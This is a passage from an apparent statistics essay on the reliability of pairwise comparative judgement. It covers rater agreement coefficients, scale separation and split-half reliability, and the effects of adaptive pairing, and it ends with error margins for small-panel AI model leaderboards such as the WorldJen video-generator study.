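| 4 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.47) | 0.34 (−0.08 to 0.66) |
| 5 | 0.83 (0.64 to 0.92) | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.58) |
| 6 | 0.71 (0.43 to 0.86) | 0.59 (0.24 to 0.80) |

The coefficient was higher with comparisons than with the five-point scale for four raters, about the same for one and lower for another. The intervals are wide because there were only 25 scans, and rater 5 is the only rater whose two intervals don't overlap. This rater gave nearly all of the repeated scans a 4 but ranked them in a similar order both times, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

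Hoeijmakers and colleagues conclude that comparison is the more reliable method. That is probably right for these scans, but comparison took about three times as long, and they didn't test whether raters could have done as well by using that time to repeat their ratings.

The design also makes the coefficients for comparisons hard to interpret. The raters ranked the 25 scans among different scans each time instead of seeing identical pairs twice, so a scan could change rank even if the rater's opinion of it hadn't changed. The software used a sorting method that cut the number of comparisons from 1,225 to about 220 by assuming that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Because raters didn't compare A with C in these cases, the method could not reveal circular triads.

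### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure is the raw rate of agreement between two raters. For a larger panel, it is the average rate across all pairs of raters. Five raters form ten pairs. If they split 4 to 1 on a comparison, six of the ten pairs agree, and if they split 3 to 2, four do.

Two people who guess will agree half the time, so 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Kendall's *coefficient of agreement*, u, rescales raw agreement to allow for this:

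u = 2 × agreement − 1

The agreement coefficient averages 0 when raters guess and equals 1 when they are unanimous. Its minimum is −1 for two raters but −0.2 for five, because some people in a larger panel must agree.

*Cohen's kappa* replaces the fixed 50% with the agreement that two particular raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer:

kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

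For example, two raters might each click on the left-hand answer 80% of the time without reading. They would agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which gives a u of 0.36. Kappa would be 0, because 68% is the agreement expected by chance when both raters choose the left-hand answer that often.

Kappa can mislead if the organiser records choices by model instead of by side. Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. Both prefer the new model on 75 prompts and the old one on 5, and they disagree on the other 20. If each rater clicks left and right equally often, kappa by side is 0.60. But each rater chose the new model 85 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 74.5% when choices are recorded by model, and kappa falls to 0.22. It falls because agreement that comes from the raters' shared preference for the new model is counted as chance. For paired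 comparisons, u or kappa by side is safer.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' pooled answers, so it corrects for habits the panel shares but not for one rater's habits. It works with any number of raters and doesn't need every rater to judge every pair, which suits panels whose members cast very different numbers of votes.

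### Two panels of three

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used two panels of three colleagues to check automatically generated test data. Each panel compared its own 75 pairs of conversations in which an AI agent helped a customer. Depending on the pair, the raters chose the conversation that was friendlier, clearer or better at resolving the problem, and they recorded whether each choice was a guess, a leaning or certain.

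| Panel and raters | Agreement | u | Cohen's kappa | Agreement when both were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, raters 1 and 2 | 81.3% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 28 of 33 |
| Panel 1, raters 1 and 3 | 65.3% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 24 of 32 |
| Panel 1, raters 2 and 3 | 70.7% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 30 of 36 |
| Panel 2, raters 1 and 2 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 13 of 16 |
| Panel 2, raters 1 and 3 | 65.3% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 15 of 22 |
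| Panel 2, raters 2 and 3 | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 27 of 37 |

The values of u, calculated from the agreement rates, are nearly the same as the kappas. Krippendorff's alpha for all 150 pairs was 0.35, equal to the average kappa. The choice of coefficient made little difference here, as expected when raters have to choose and use both answers about equally often.

The differences between raters are much larger. The lowest agreement, 56%, is hard to distinguish from guessing, since two people choosing at random would agree on at least 42 of 75 pairs about 18% of the time. Alpha was 0.45 for the first panel and 0.24 for the second, but the panels judged different conversations, so the gap may come from the raters or from the conversations. Chang and colleagues could have told which if both panels had also judged some of the same pairs.

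### Close items or different tastes

Low agreement doesn't prove that the raters were bad, as the earlier example of a 60% preference showed. If two raters each independently prefer A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Probability of preferring A | Agreement | u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 |

Raters in the PADMÉ panels agreed 67.6% of the time on average, about what would be expected if each had an 80% chance of making the more popular choice on every pair. A fixed pass mark such as "kappa above 0.6" therefore penalises studies of similar items, which are often the studies that most need human raters.

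Agreement among Hoeijmakers and colleagues' six raters depended on which items they ranked. Their rankings had an intraclass correlation of 0.785 on the set whose scans varied more in quality and 0.562 on the other set. These figures are for the average of the six rankings, and for a single rater's ranking they would be about 0.38 and 0.18.

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% of choices favour A over B. Everyone might find the two close and pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Two different raters agree 58% of the time in either case. But a rater who sees the pair again makes the same choice only 58% of the time in the first case, and every time in the second. If raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they probably differ in taste, unless they are just remembering their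 earlier answers.

When the items are models, each rater's totals give similar evidence without any repeats. In the invented study, A might beat B by 60 to 40 because each of the five raters preferred A on 12 of the 20 prompts. The same total could come from three raters who preferred A on 18 prompts and two who preferred it on 3. If all five had the same 60% preference for A, their counts would usually lie between 8 and 16, so counts of 18 and 3 suggest that the raters really do differ. The two tasters of roast pork in Bradley's example differed in this way. Such differences also widen the margin of error for any claim about people outside the panel.

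Confidence ratings help too, because people should feel unsure about close items. Across the six pairings in the PADMÉ panels, raters agreed 78% of the time when both were certain and 61% of the time otherwise, so close items explain some of the disagreement. But in 39 of 176 cases, two raters were both certain and chose opposite conversations. They may have had different tastes or understood the criterion differently. A narrower question can reduce differences in understanding. Hoeijmakers and colleagues suggest asking, for instance, how well a scan shows a specific kind of liver disease instead of how good it is overall.

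In *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), five raters compared AI-written scripts for short Chinese dramas. For each pair, they also recorded their confidence, their main reason and a line from the script as evidence. If raters are hesitant and give weak reasons, the two scripts may be close. If some confidently prefer one script for its pacing and others confidently prefer the other for its dialogue, the raters may differ in taste.

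In one set of 135 pairs, Zhang and Su's raters were unanimous on 81, split 4 to 1 on 33 and split 3 to 2 on 21. On average, two raters agreed on 81% of pairs. If every pair had been equally hard and the raters had chosen independently, the same average agreement would have meant about 77 unanimous pairs, 46 splits of 4 to 1 and 12 of 3 to 2. The extra unanimous pairs and 3 to 2 splits indicate that some pairs were much harder or more divisive than others, and a single agreement coefficient doesn't show this variation.

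Zhang and Su treat four votes out of five as the smallest stable majority, because every three-person subpanel would have the same majority. When the vote is 3 to 2, 30% of three-person subpanels would reverse the result. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only subsets of the same five people, so it doesn't show whether another panel would agree. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing A, a panel of five produces a majority of at least four about 42% of the time, and about one in five of those majorities favours B.

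### When one rater stands out

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk look for raters whose choices differ from everyone else's. They leave out each rater in turn, fit the scale to the others' choices, and calculate how probable the missing rater's choices would be on that scale. For any unusually low log-likelihood, they divide its distance below the first quartile by the distance between the first and third quartiles. They recommend investigating anyone whose result is near or above 1.5.

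Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk demonstrate the method on a study in which 18 raters compared tone-mapping programs, which adapt high-contrast video for ordinary screens. One rater's result was 2.72. A plot of how often each rater chose each program showed that this rater differed from the others on three programs but otherwise followed much the same pattern. They found no good reason to discard this rater's data, so they kept it.

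Small panels most need a check for outlying raters, even though the check is least reliable for them. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations, an outlier caused the largest errors when there were few other raters, and outliers were harder to detect when raters repeated their comparisons only a few times. They therefore advise having every rater make the same comparisons at least three times.

Quartiles also mean little with only five raters, because they depend on which definition is used. If the five log-likelihoods are −190, −178, −176, −175 and −172, the result for the rater with the lowest value is 4.0 under one common definition, which is above the threshold, and 1.3 under another, which is not.

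Removing a dissenter always raises a panel's average agreement. Without rater 3, the first PADMÉ panel's average would rise from 72% to 81%, even though the other two raters' choices would not change. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude a rater, especially if the dissenter represents many of the eventual users.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the other raters' opinions gives better grounds for doubting a rater. Examples are about as many circular triads as random choices would produce, reversed choices on most repeated pairs, or a strong preference for one side of the screen. The organiser can also include pairs with a known answer. Zhang and Su mixed in 30 pairs in which one script was a deliberately damaged copy of the other, and set a pass mark of 75% in advance. All five raters exceeded it. Speed is harder to interpret. The same five raters spent between 237 and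 866 minutes on 96 pairs, but even the fastest averaged about two and a half minutes a pair.

If the evidence against a rater remains unclear, the organiser can fit the scale with and without that person and publish both versions. Refitting takes only a few seconds per rater in a panel of five, and readers can see whether any model's position depends on one person's choices.

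## Estimating the reliability of the whole scale

Two coefficients measure the reliability of the whole scale rather than agreement on single choices. *Scale separation reliability* (SSR) compares the spread of the scores with their standard errors, and *split-half reliability* (SHR) compares the scores from one half of the panel with those from the other.

### Scale separation reliability

A program that fits the Bradley–Terry model usually prints a standard error beside each score, which is the typical size of the random error in that score. Random errors push scores apart as well as together, so the estimated scores are on average more spread out than the true ones. SSR subtracts this extra spread and asks what share of the variance is left:

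SSR = (variance of scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of scores

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and every standard error is 0.6. The variance is 2.25 and the squared standard error is 0.36, so SSR is (2.25 − 0.36) / 2.25 = 0.84. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the standard errors, so the squared standard error would fall to 0.09. The variance of the scores would fall to about 1.98, because it would contain less error, and SSR would rise to (1.98 − 0.09) / 1.98, or about 0.95. If the standard errors are larger than the standard deviation of the scores, SSR is negative, and the data don't separate the items at all.

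Some programs instead print a separation index, G, which is the estimated standard deviation of the true scores divided by the typical standard error. SSR equals G² / (1 + G²). In the example, G is 2.29, which again gives an SSR of 0.84. Kinnear and colleagues warn that some researchers may have used a wrong version of the formula, so a published SSR is worth checking by hand where possible.

SSR came from the Rasch model, which exam researchers use to analyse tests. The model treats each answer as a contest between a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and its equation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model's. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody had checked whether SSR means the same thing when items compete with each other. They took 27 sets of comparisons from earlier assessments, split each set's raters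 into halves in up to 1,000 ways, and compared SSR with the correlation between the two halves' scores.

The fairest test by Verhavert and colleagues compares the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves, since both then rest on the same amount of data. Allowing for the small number of datasets, the two could differ by up to about 0.3 in either direction. They consider this difference small and conclude that SSR reflects how well one group's scores would match another's. That may be true on average, but in a single study an SSR of 0.8 could go with a correlation of 0.5.

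One reason for the discrepancy is that the formula contains nothing about who made which choice. Take Bradley's two tasters of roast pork. If we fit a separate scale to each taster's choices, the two sets of scores correlate at −0.87, because the first taster's least favourite diet was the second's favourite. The SSR of the pooled scale is negative, a fair verdict on 30 comparisons. But suppose each taster had made ten times as many comparisons and chosen in the same proportions. The pooled scores would stay the same, the squared standard errors would fall to a tenth, and SSR would rise to about 0.87, while the tasters' own scores would still correlate at −0.87. (The usual standard errors also treat all these choices as independent, which makes them too small when two people made every one.)

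Small panels can therefore have respectable SSRs. Eight of the datasets that Verhavert and colleagues analysed came from panels of four to nine raters, and their SSRs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. The highest came from seven recruitment consultants who compared 42 CVs. Two groups of about 50 psychology students compared the same CVs and reached only 0.62 and 0.66. The consultants made more comparisons per CV (22 against 15), but with 15 they would still have reached about 0.83. Their higher SSR could mean that they judged more carefully than the students, or that seven people in one profession have fewer different opinions to average, which would also keep the CVs' scores far apart.

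An overview of 16 comparative judgement exercises from 1998 to 2015, cited in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found SSRs between 0.73 and 0.99, above the reliability examiners usually achieve when they mark essays against a scheme. Advocates of comparative judgement often point to this difference, but raters see each script many times in a comparison study, whereas examiners may mark it only once or twice. Averaging many marks for each script would make marking more reliable too.

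### Split-half reliability

Unlike SSR, SHR takes into account which rater made each choice. Researchers randomly divide the raters into two groups, fit a separate scale to each group's choices, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because the result of a single division depends partly on chance, they usually repeat this 100 or 1,000 times and report the mean or median correlation. If raters have different tastes, the two groups' scores will tend to differ, which lowers SHR.

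The result is too pessimistic about the full panel, since each scale uses only half the data. The *Spearman–Brown correction* estimates what the correlation would be between two panels of the full size:

corrected reliability = 2 × SHR / (1 + SHR)

An SHR of 0.60 gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 for the full panel. Suppose the scores from half a panel have a variance of 1, of which 0.60 is true variance and 0.40 is error. Two such sets of scores correlate at 0.60. The full panel is twice as large, so its scores have half the error variance, 0.20, and the share of variance that is true rises to 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

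The correction assumes that doubling the panel halves the error, which requires the added raters to make independent errors. It also assumes equal halves. Five raters can only be split into two and three, which can be done in ten ways, so 100 random splits will repeat the same ten. The halves may also have very different numbers of votes. In *WorldJen*, one of seven raters cast more than a quarter of the votes, so the group containing that rater would often have far more data than the other.

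A high SHR doesn't mean that the two groups agree on how far apart the items are. If every gap in one group's scale is twice as large as in the other's, the correlation is still 1. Both groups also come from the same panel, so a taste that all its members share raises SHR however the organiser divides them.

### The two coefficients in 101 sessions

The largest comparison of SSR and SHR so far is Kinnear and colleagues' meta-analysis. They asked for the original choices behind 102 published studies and received them for 33. For another 44, researchers replied that they couldn't supply the data, usually because it no longer existed. Researchers also sent in further reports, which brought the collection to 101 judgement sessions from 41 papers, about three quarters of them on education. Kinnear and colleagues then recalculated both coefficients the same way for every session, using 100 random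 splits for SHR.

| | SSR | SHR |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Lowest | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Highest | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sessions above 0.70 | 95% | 67% |

One sentence in the paper describes SSR as systematically lower than SHR, but the paper's figures show that SSR is usually higher.

Much of the difference between SHR and SSR arises because SHR is calculated from half the data. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the median SHR from 0.79 to 0.88, close to the median SSR of 0.91. Kinnear and colleagues also found that SSR matched the corrected SHR more closely than the uncorrected one. SHR and SSR had a correlation of 0.86 across the 64 sessions known not to have used adaptive pairing.

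The largest gap between SSR and SHR came from an unpublished study with nine novice raters. SSR was 0.76, above the usual threshold of 0.70, but SHR was only 0.26, or 0.41 after correction. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that the small number of judgments may have lowered SHR, which is particularly sensitive to differences of opinion between raters. That sensitivity makes SHR worth calculating for anyone who wants to know whether nine other novices would produce the same scale.

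Kinnear and colleagues nevertheless recommend that most researchers report only SSR, with the threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.80. To test this rule, they split each panel in half and checked whether the SSR of one half predicted its correlation with the other. The correlation was above 0.70 in 32 of the 35 sessions where the half-panel's SSR was above 0.80, and in 25 of the 26 where SSR was above 0.85.

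The rule works well for studies like those in the sample but is less convincing for a panel of five, because the typical session had 22 raters and the halves came from the same pool of people. Computing SHR requires no additional votes, so a study with a small panel should report it too. Kinnear and colleagues recommend SHR when a study applies the method in a substantially new way, for example to items that raters may find hard to judge.

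In their analysis, the number of raters didn't significantly predict either coefficient once they had accounted for the number of comparisons and the number of items. This doesn't show that five raters are as good as fifty, because the estimated effect of more raters on SHR was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and few of the sessions had small panels. The paper also quotes earlier advice to use at least ten judges in any study.

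More comparisons don't guarantee a high SSR either. In three taste tests of coffee, ice cream and pizza, each product was compared over 100 times, but SSR stayed below 0.80. Consumers like different foods, and when their preferences cancel out, the average scores are close together.

### How many comparisons per item

Published advice on the number of comparisons uses two ways of counting. For their headline advice of "ten comparisons for every representation", Kinnear and colleagues divide the total number of comparisons by the number of items. Most of the other recommendations are based on the number of comparisons each item appears in, which is twice as high because every comparison involves two items. With 300 comparisons of 30 essays, the first count is ten per essay and the second is 20.

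A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 studies, also led by San Verhavert, recommends 10 to 14 appearances per item for an SSR of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) recommends at least 41. The table presents all of these recommendations in comparable terms.

| Source | Appearances per item | Comparisons for 30 essays | Aim |
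|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 meta-analysis | 10 to 14 | 150 to 210 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 300 | SSR of at least 0.80 |
| 2019 meta-analysis | 26 to 37 | 390 to 555 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | 615 | An SSR close to the true reliability |

RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a post promoting comparative-judgement software, presents the new advice as a reduction from 26–37 comparisons per item to about 10. Counted the same way as the older figure, the new one is 20, and the older figure was for a higher SSR. Kinnear and colleagues make a similar mistake when they recommend at least 20 appearances per item for new applications but explain this as multiplying the number of items by 20. That would give 40 appearances per item, because each comparison involves two items.

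Twenty appearances is a fairly low threshold. The lines that Kinnear and colleagues fitted to their data predict that a session with exactly 20 will have an SSR of about 0.85 but an SHR of only about 0.66, or 0.79 after correction. Doubling the appearances to 40 adds about 0.02 to the predicted SSR and 0.05 to the predicted SHR. Individual sessions vary widely around these lines, which explain less than 30% of the variation in either coefficient.

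Crompvoets and colleagues used simulations to study how much data it takes before SSR can be trusted. Because the true scores are known in a simulation, they could compare SSR with the true reliability, which they defined as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. They simulated sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 items with different amounts of true variation, and added comparisons until each item had appeared 200 times. With 41 appearances per item, SSR was usually no more than 0.10 below the true reliability, even in the most demanding case (20 items whose true scores had a variance of 0.5). Reducing the margin to 0.05 took 72 appearances per item, and reducing it to 0.03 took 112.

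So a scale with 20 appearances per item may be reliable, but its SSR is weak evidence that it is. With few comparisons, SSR can also be too high by chance. In one set of simulations, all 30 items were equally good, so the true reliability was zero, and SSR overestimated it on average until each item had appeared about 25 times. The simulated raters all shared the same view of the items. Crompvoets and colleagues name disagreement among raters as a situation in which SSR may be too high, and their figure of 41 does not protect against it.

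These thresholds are not much use for ranking a few models. In the invented study, each of the six models appears in 500 comparisons, far above every recommended threshold, but that count doesn't show how many people made the choices.

### Adaptive pairing

A comparison between two close items is more informative than one with an obvious winner. Statisticians measure the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for two equal items and 0.09 when one item wins 90% of the time. *Adaptive pairing* uses the results so far to choose each new pair, so that raters mostly compare items with similar provisional scores. Supporters say it produces a reliable scale with fewer comparisons.

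Early scores contain a lot of luck. If 20 identical essays were paired and a coin toss decided every comparison, ten would win the first round and ten would lose. An extreme adaptive program would then pair winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The ten first-round results would be the only link between the groups, and since the winners won all ten, maximum likelihood would put the two groups infinitely far apart.

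A few later comparisons between the groups may not correct the error. If ten more comparisons pair essays from different groups and split evenly, the first-round winners lead by 15 to 5, a gap of 1.1 logits between essays of equal quality. With random pairing, nine more rounds would add about 47 comparisons between the groups, and the gap would shrink to about 0.35 logits on average.

Adaptive pairing thus preserves chance differences that random pairing would correct. The exaggerated gaps increase the variance of the scores, and the usual standard errors don't account for how the program picked the pairs, so SSR rises. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that SSR can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random. Some scales based on random data would therefore pass a fixed threshold of 0.8. A prior or penalty on large scores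 doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that current penalties don't fully remove the bias from adaptive schedules.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then looked for the effect in real judgments of English essays by 16-year-olds. An adaptive study reported an SSR of 0.97. To find out how far it had stretched the scale, they had every essay in a subset compared with every other. The reliability implied by these comparisons was 0.82, and a separate study without adaptive pairing had an SSR of 0.70. (They later revised the two lower figures to 0.84 and 0.72.)

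The adaptive study's deflated reliability was still higher than the non-adaptive study's, but the non-adaptive scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Any extra reliability from adaptive pairing did not bring the scores closer to those marks.

Kinnear and colleagues' data show the same pattern across studies. The 19 adaptive sessions, all with fewer than 52 appearances per item, had an average SSR of 0.92, while the 32 non-adaptive sessions in that range averaged 0.85. The difference is in the expected direction, but inflation may not be its only cause, since the sessions involved different items and raters. Because of this difference, Kinnear and colleagues excluded the adaptive sessions when they worked out their advice. But RM Compare's post applies that advice to its own software, which uses adaptive pairing.

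The criticism has changed practice somewhat. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative-judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the software developers' remedy. RM Compare now tells users that the concerns about inflation have been understood and addressed, and cites a study of spoken language in which SHR and expert ratings supported a high SSR. Checks like these are stronger evidence than the company's assurance, and they need to be repeated in each new study.

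Some small panels still use adaptive pairing. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, had law examiners reassess 107 exam papers on RM Compare, with four examiners for one course and five for the other. Each examiner made 90 comparisons, so every paper appeared about 15 times. SSR was between 0.85 and 0.89. Over 90% of the resulting grades were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched it exactly. The original grades are an imperfect standard, since each was normally given by a single examiner. Still, reviewers who examined the papers with discrepant grades found that the examiners making the comparisons had often favoured structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning. This shared preference would tend to raise SSR.

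When there are only a few models to rank, raters can compare every pair, and adaptive pairing adds little. For a larger set, pairing models at random, with each appearing equally often, keeps SSR interpretable. If a study has already used adaptive pairing, the organiser can collect every comparison among a subset of the items, as Vitello and Bramley did, and check whether the gaps on the original scale are too wide.

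### Outlying items and small sets of items

SSR depends on which items are in the study as well as on how precisely the raters measured them. Suppose three models score −0.2, 0 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.15. The variance of the scores is 0.04 and the squared standard error is 0.0225, so SSR is 0.44. Adding one very weak model with a score of −2 and the same standard error raises the variance to 1.03 and SSR to 0.98.

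Including the weak model makes the coefficient excellent but adds no information about the other three. If the errors are independent, two neighbours among those three would still swap places in about one in six repeats of the study. A developer could raise the SSR of almost any leaderboard by including an obsolete model that loses nearly every vote. SHR has the same weakness, because both halves of the panel will rank the obsolete model last, and that agreement dominates the correlation.

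A simple safeguard is to recalculate SSR without the most extreme items, or only for the models that readers want to compare. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) suggests switching to measures more closely tied to uncertainty about each item's rank, partly because SSR is a borrowed concept and its meaning in comparative judgement is still unsettled.

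With so few items, even the choice of variance formula matters. The calculation above divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of items, as most statistical software does. Dividing by the number of items instead would reduce the SSR of the three close models from 0.44 to 0.16.

SHR has a further problem when there are few items, which is that a correlation based on six points is very imprecise. The standard way to find its margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a value z whose error is roughly normal:

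z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(number of items − 3)

For six models and a split-half correlation of 0.9, z is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval for z is 0.34 to 2.60, which corresponds to correlations from 0.33 to 0.99. With 30 items, the interval for the same correlation would be 0.80 to 0.95. The formula treats the items as a random sample and is only approximate for as few as six, but the difference between the two intervals is large enough to matter.

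Averaging over 100 splits doesn't narrow the interval much, because every split uses the same six models and the same raters. With only six models, the correlation can also pass a threshold by chance. If two halves of a panel produced unrelated scores, their correlation would still exceed 0.70 about 6% of the time.

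## Error margins when a few people supply most of the judgments

The size of a standard error depends on which parts of the study are assumed to change if it is repeated. If the same people judge the same outputs again, the scores may hardly change, but with new people or new outputs they may change a lot. *WorldJen*, in which seven people compared six video generators, shows how large the difference can be.

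### Standard errors when every vote is independent

Suppose there are K items and n comparisons of each pair, and each comparison is an independent draw with the win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The variance of the gap between two scores is then about

variance of a gap = 2 / (K × n × p(1 − p))

where p is one item's chance of beating the other, and p(1 − p) is the average over all pairs. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The number of items matters because A's and B's results against the other items also help to show how far apart A and B are.

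The invented study has six models and 100 comparisons per pair, and p(1 − p) averages 0.207. The variance is 2 / (6 × 100 × 0.207) = 0.016, so the standard error is 0.13 logits and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or ±0.25. A's lead of 0.4 over B is larger than the margin, and C's lead of 0.2 over D is smaller.

The standard errors that a program prints beside two scores aren't enough to calculate the error in the gap, because the errors in the scores are related. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the correct formula:

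variance of a gap = variance of i + variance of j − 2 × covariance of i and j

In an example with three items, the first item's score is fixed at 0. The other two scores have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486. The difference between these two scores therefore has a variance of 0.142 and a standard error of 0.38. Leaving out the covariance would give a standard error of 1.06, nearly three times as large.

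For the same reason, overlapping intervals don't prove that two items are tied. Mattos and Ramos reanalysed a study in which people chose the moister-looking of two images. One image's score had an interval of −2.07 to 1.98 and another's had an interval of −1.87 to 2.18, yet their order was almost certain under the model. Most of the uncertainty was about where the whole set of scores lay, which shifts every image's score up or down together.

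### A margin of 20 points

In *WorldJen*, six models each made one video for each of 50 prompts, which gave 300 videos and 750 pairs. Raters didn't know which model had made which video, had to watch for at least ten seconds, and could not declare a tie. They were instructed to judge how faithfully a video followed the prompt, not how polished it looked.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Score (logits) |
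|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1595 to 1635 | 0.66 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1552 to 1592 | 0.41 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1518 | 1500 to 1538 | 0.10 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1460 to 1500 | −0.12 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1462 | 1443 to 1482 | −0.22 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1333 to 1376 | −0.83 |

The intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which estimates error by resampling the data. The program creates 1,000 samples, each made by drawing 2,696 votes at random from the 2,696 real ones and putting each vote back before the next draw, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits the scale to each sample. A model's interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its 1,000 ratings.

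The independence formula gives the same answer. (This calculation and the corrections that follow use *WorldJen*'s published figures, but they do not appear in the paper.) There were about 180 votes per pair, and p(1 − p) averages 0.221 at the fitted scores. For one score measured from the average of all six, the variance is

(K − 1) / (K² × n × p(1 − p)) = 5 / (36 × 180 × 0.221) = 0.0035

The standard error is 0.059 logits, or 10 rating points, and the margin is ±20 points. The bootstrap agrees with the formula because resampling individual votes also treats each vote as independent.

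By this standard the scale looks excellent, and its scale separation reliability would be about 0.99. Veo leads Kling by 42 points, which is 0.244 logits before rounding (the rounded scores give 0.25). The gap has a standard error of 0.091, so it is 2.7 standard errors wide. If the models were equal, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

The paper describes Wan v2.2, LTX-2 and Hunyuan as statistically indistinguishable, but its intervals for Wan v2.2 and Hunyuan don't overlap. Those two models are 56 points apart, or 3.5 standard errors, slightly more than the 54 points between Kling in the "top tier" and Wan v2.2 in the middle one. Calling the three models indistinguishable is sensibly cautious, but it implies that the intervals are too narrow.

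### Votes that share a rater, a prompt or a video

The formula would suit a study in which 2,696 different people each judged one pair of videos, with new videos every time. In the actual study, votes shared raters, prompts and videos, and votes that share any of these tend to have errors in the same direction, which statisticians call clustering.

A rater who cares most about smooth motion will repeatedly favour the same models. A prompt about a crowd may suit a model that draws people well, whoever is judging. Because each model made only one video per prompt, a lucky attempt by Veo could beat all five rivals. Each video in the study took part in about 18 votes, so one lucky or unlucky attempt affected many votes.

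*WorldJen* also reports results that show the effect of shared videos. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded all 300 videos, and the authors converted its grades into 750 wins and losses. They then resampled whole prompts instead of single votes, which gave margins of ±55 to ±69 points. The formula for 750 independent votes gives only about ±41. The AI's margins don't apply to the human votes, which are different data, but they show that resampling prompts can widen an interval by half.

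The study didn't redraw prompts for the human votes, but the agreement between raters gives a rough idea of what redrawing them would have shown. If every choice had been an independent draw from the win rates that the scores imply, two raters would have agreed about 56% of the time on the same pair of videos. They agreed 66.9% of the time, so some videos were noticeably better or worse than their model's average, and different raters saw the same differences.

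The extra agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between two raters' choices on the same pair. With 3.6 votes per pair, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (3.6 − 1) × 0.25 = 1.65

and the standard error of the gap between Veo and Kling rises from 0.09 to 0.12. This covers only votes on the same pair of videos. If the correlation comes entirely from single videos that did unusually well or badly against all five rivals, the standard error is about 0.17. Veo's lead then falls to between 2.1 and 1.4 standard errors, so 50 new prompts might well have put Kling level.

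Agreement among raters is usually a good sign, but here it also means that a fourth or fifth vote on the same two videos adds less information than a first vote on two new ones.

### These seven people, or people like them

"Veo beats Kling" can be a claim about only the seven raters and 300 videos in the study. If the same people judged the same videos again, only their own inconsistency could change the result. One rater, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 673 (89.7%), though they may have remembered some of the pairs. If the other raters were equally consistent, the standard error of the gap between Veo and Kling would be only about 0.04 logits, and Veo's lead would be more than five times that. The published intervals would then be too wide for this narrow claim.

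Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know something broader, namely which model people in general would prefer. A test of that claim needs new raters. Suppose that each rater, given unlimited pairs of videos, would settle on some personal gap between Veo and Kling, and that these personal gaps have a standard deviation of τ across the population. The variance then has a second part:

variance of a gap = 2 / (K × n × p(1 − p)) + τ² / (effective number of raters)

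If all raters cast equally many votes, the effective number is simply the number of raters. Otherwise it is smaller:

effective number = (total votes)² / (sum of each rater's votes squared)

In *WorldJen*, three of the seven raters (the co-author, a mathematician and a social scientist) judged all 750 pairs. The other four cast 150, 147, 99 and 50 votes. The first three therefore supplied 83% of the data, and the effective number of raters is 2,696² / (3 × 750² + 150² + 147² + 99² + 50²), or about 4.2. For a claim about people in general, the panel is about as informative as four raters who each cast the same number of votes.

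The table shows how different values of τ would affect Veo's lead. It does not account for clustering by prompt and video, which would widen the error margins further.

| Standard deviation of raters' personal gaps (τ) | Standard error of the gap | Veo's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.9 |

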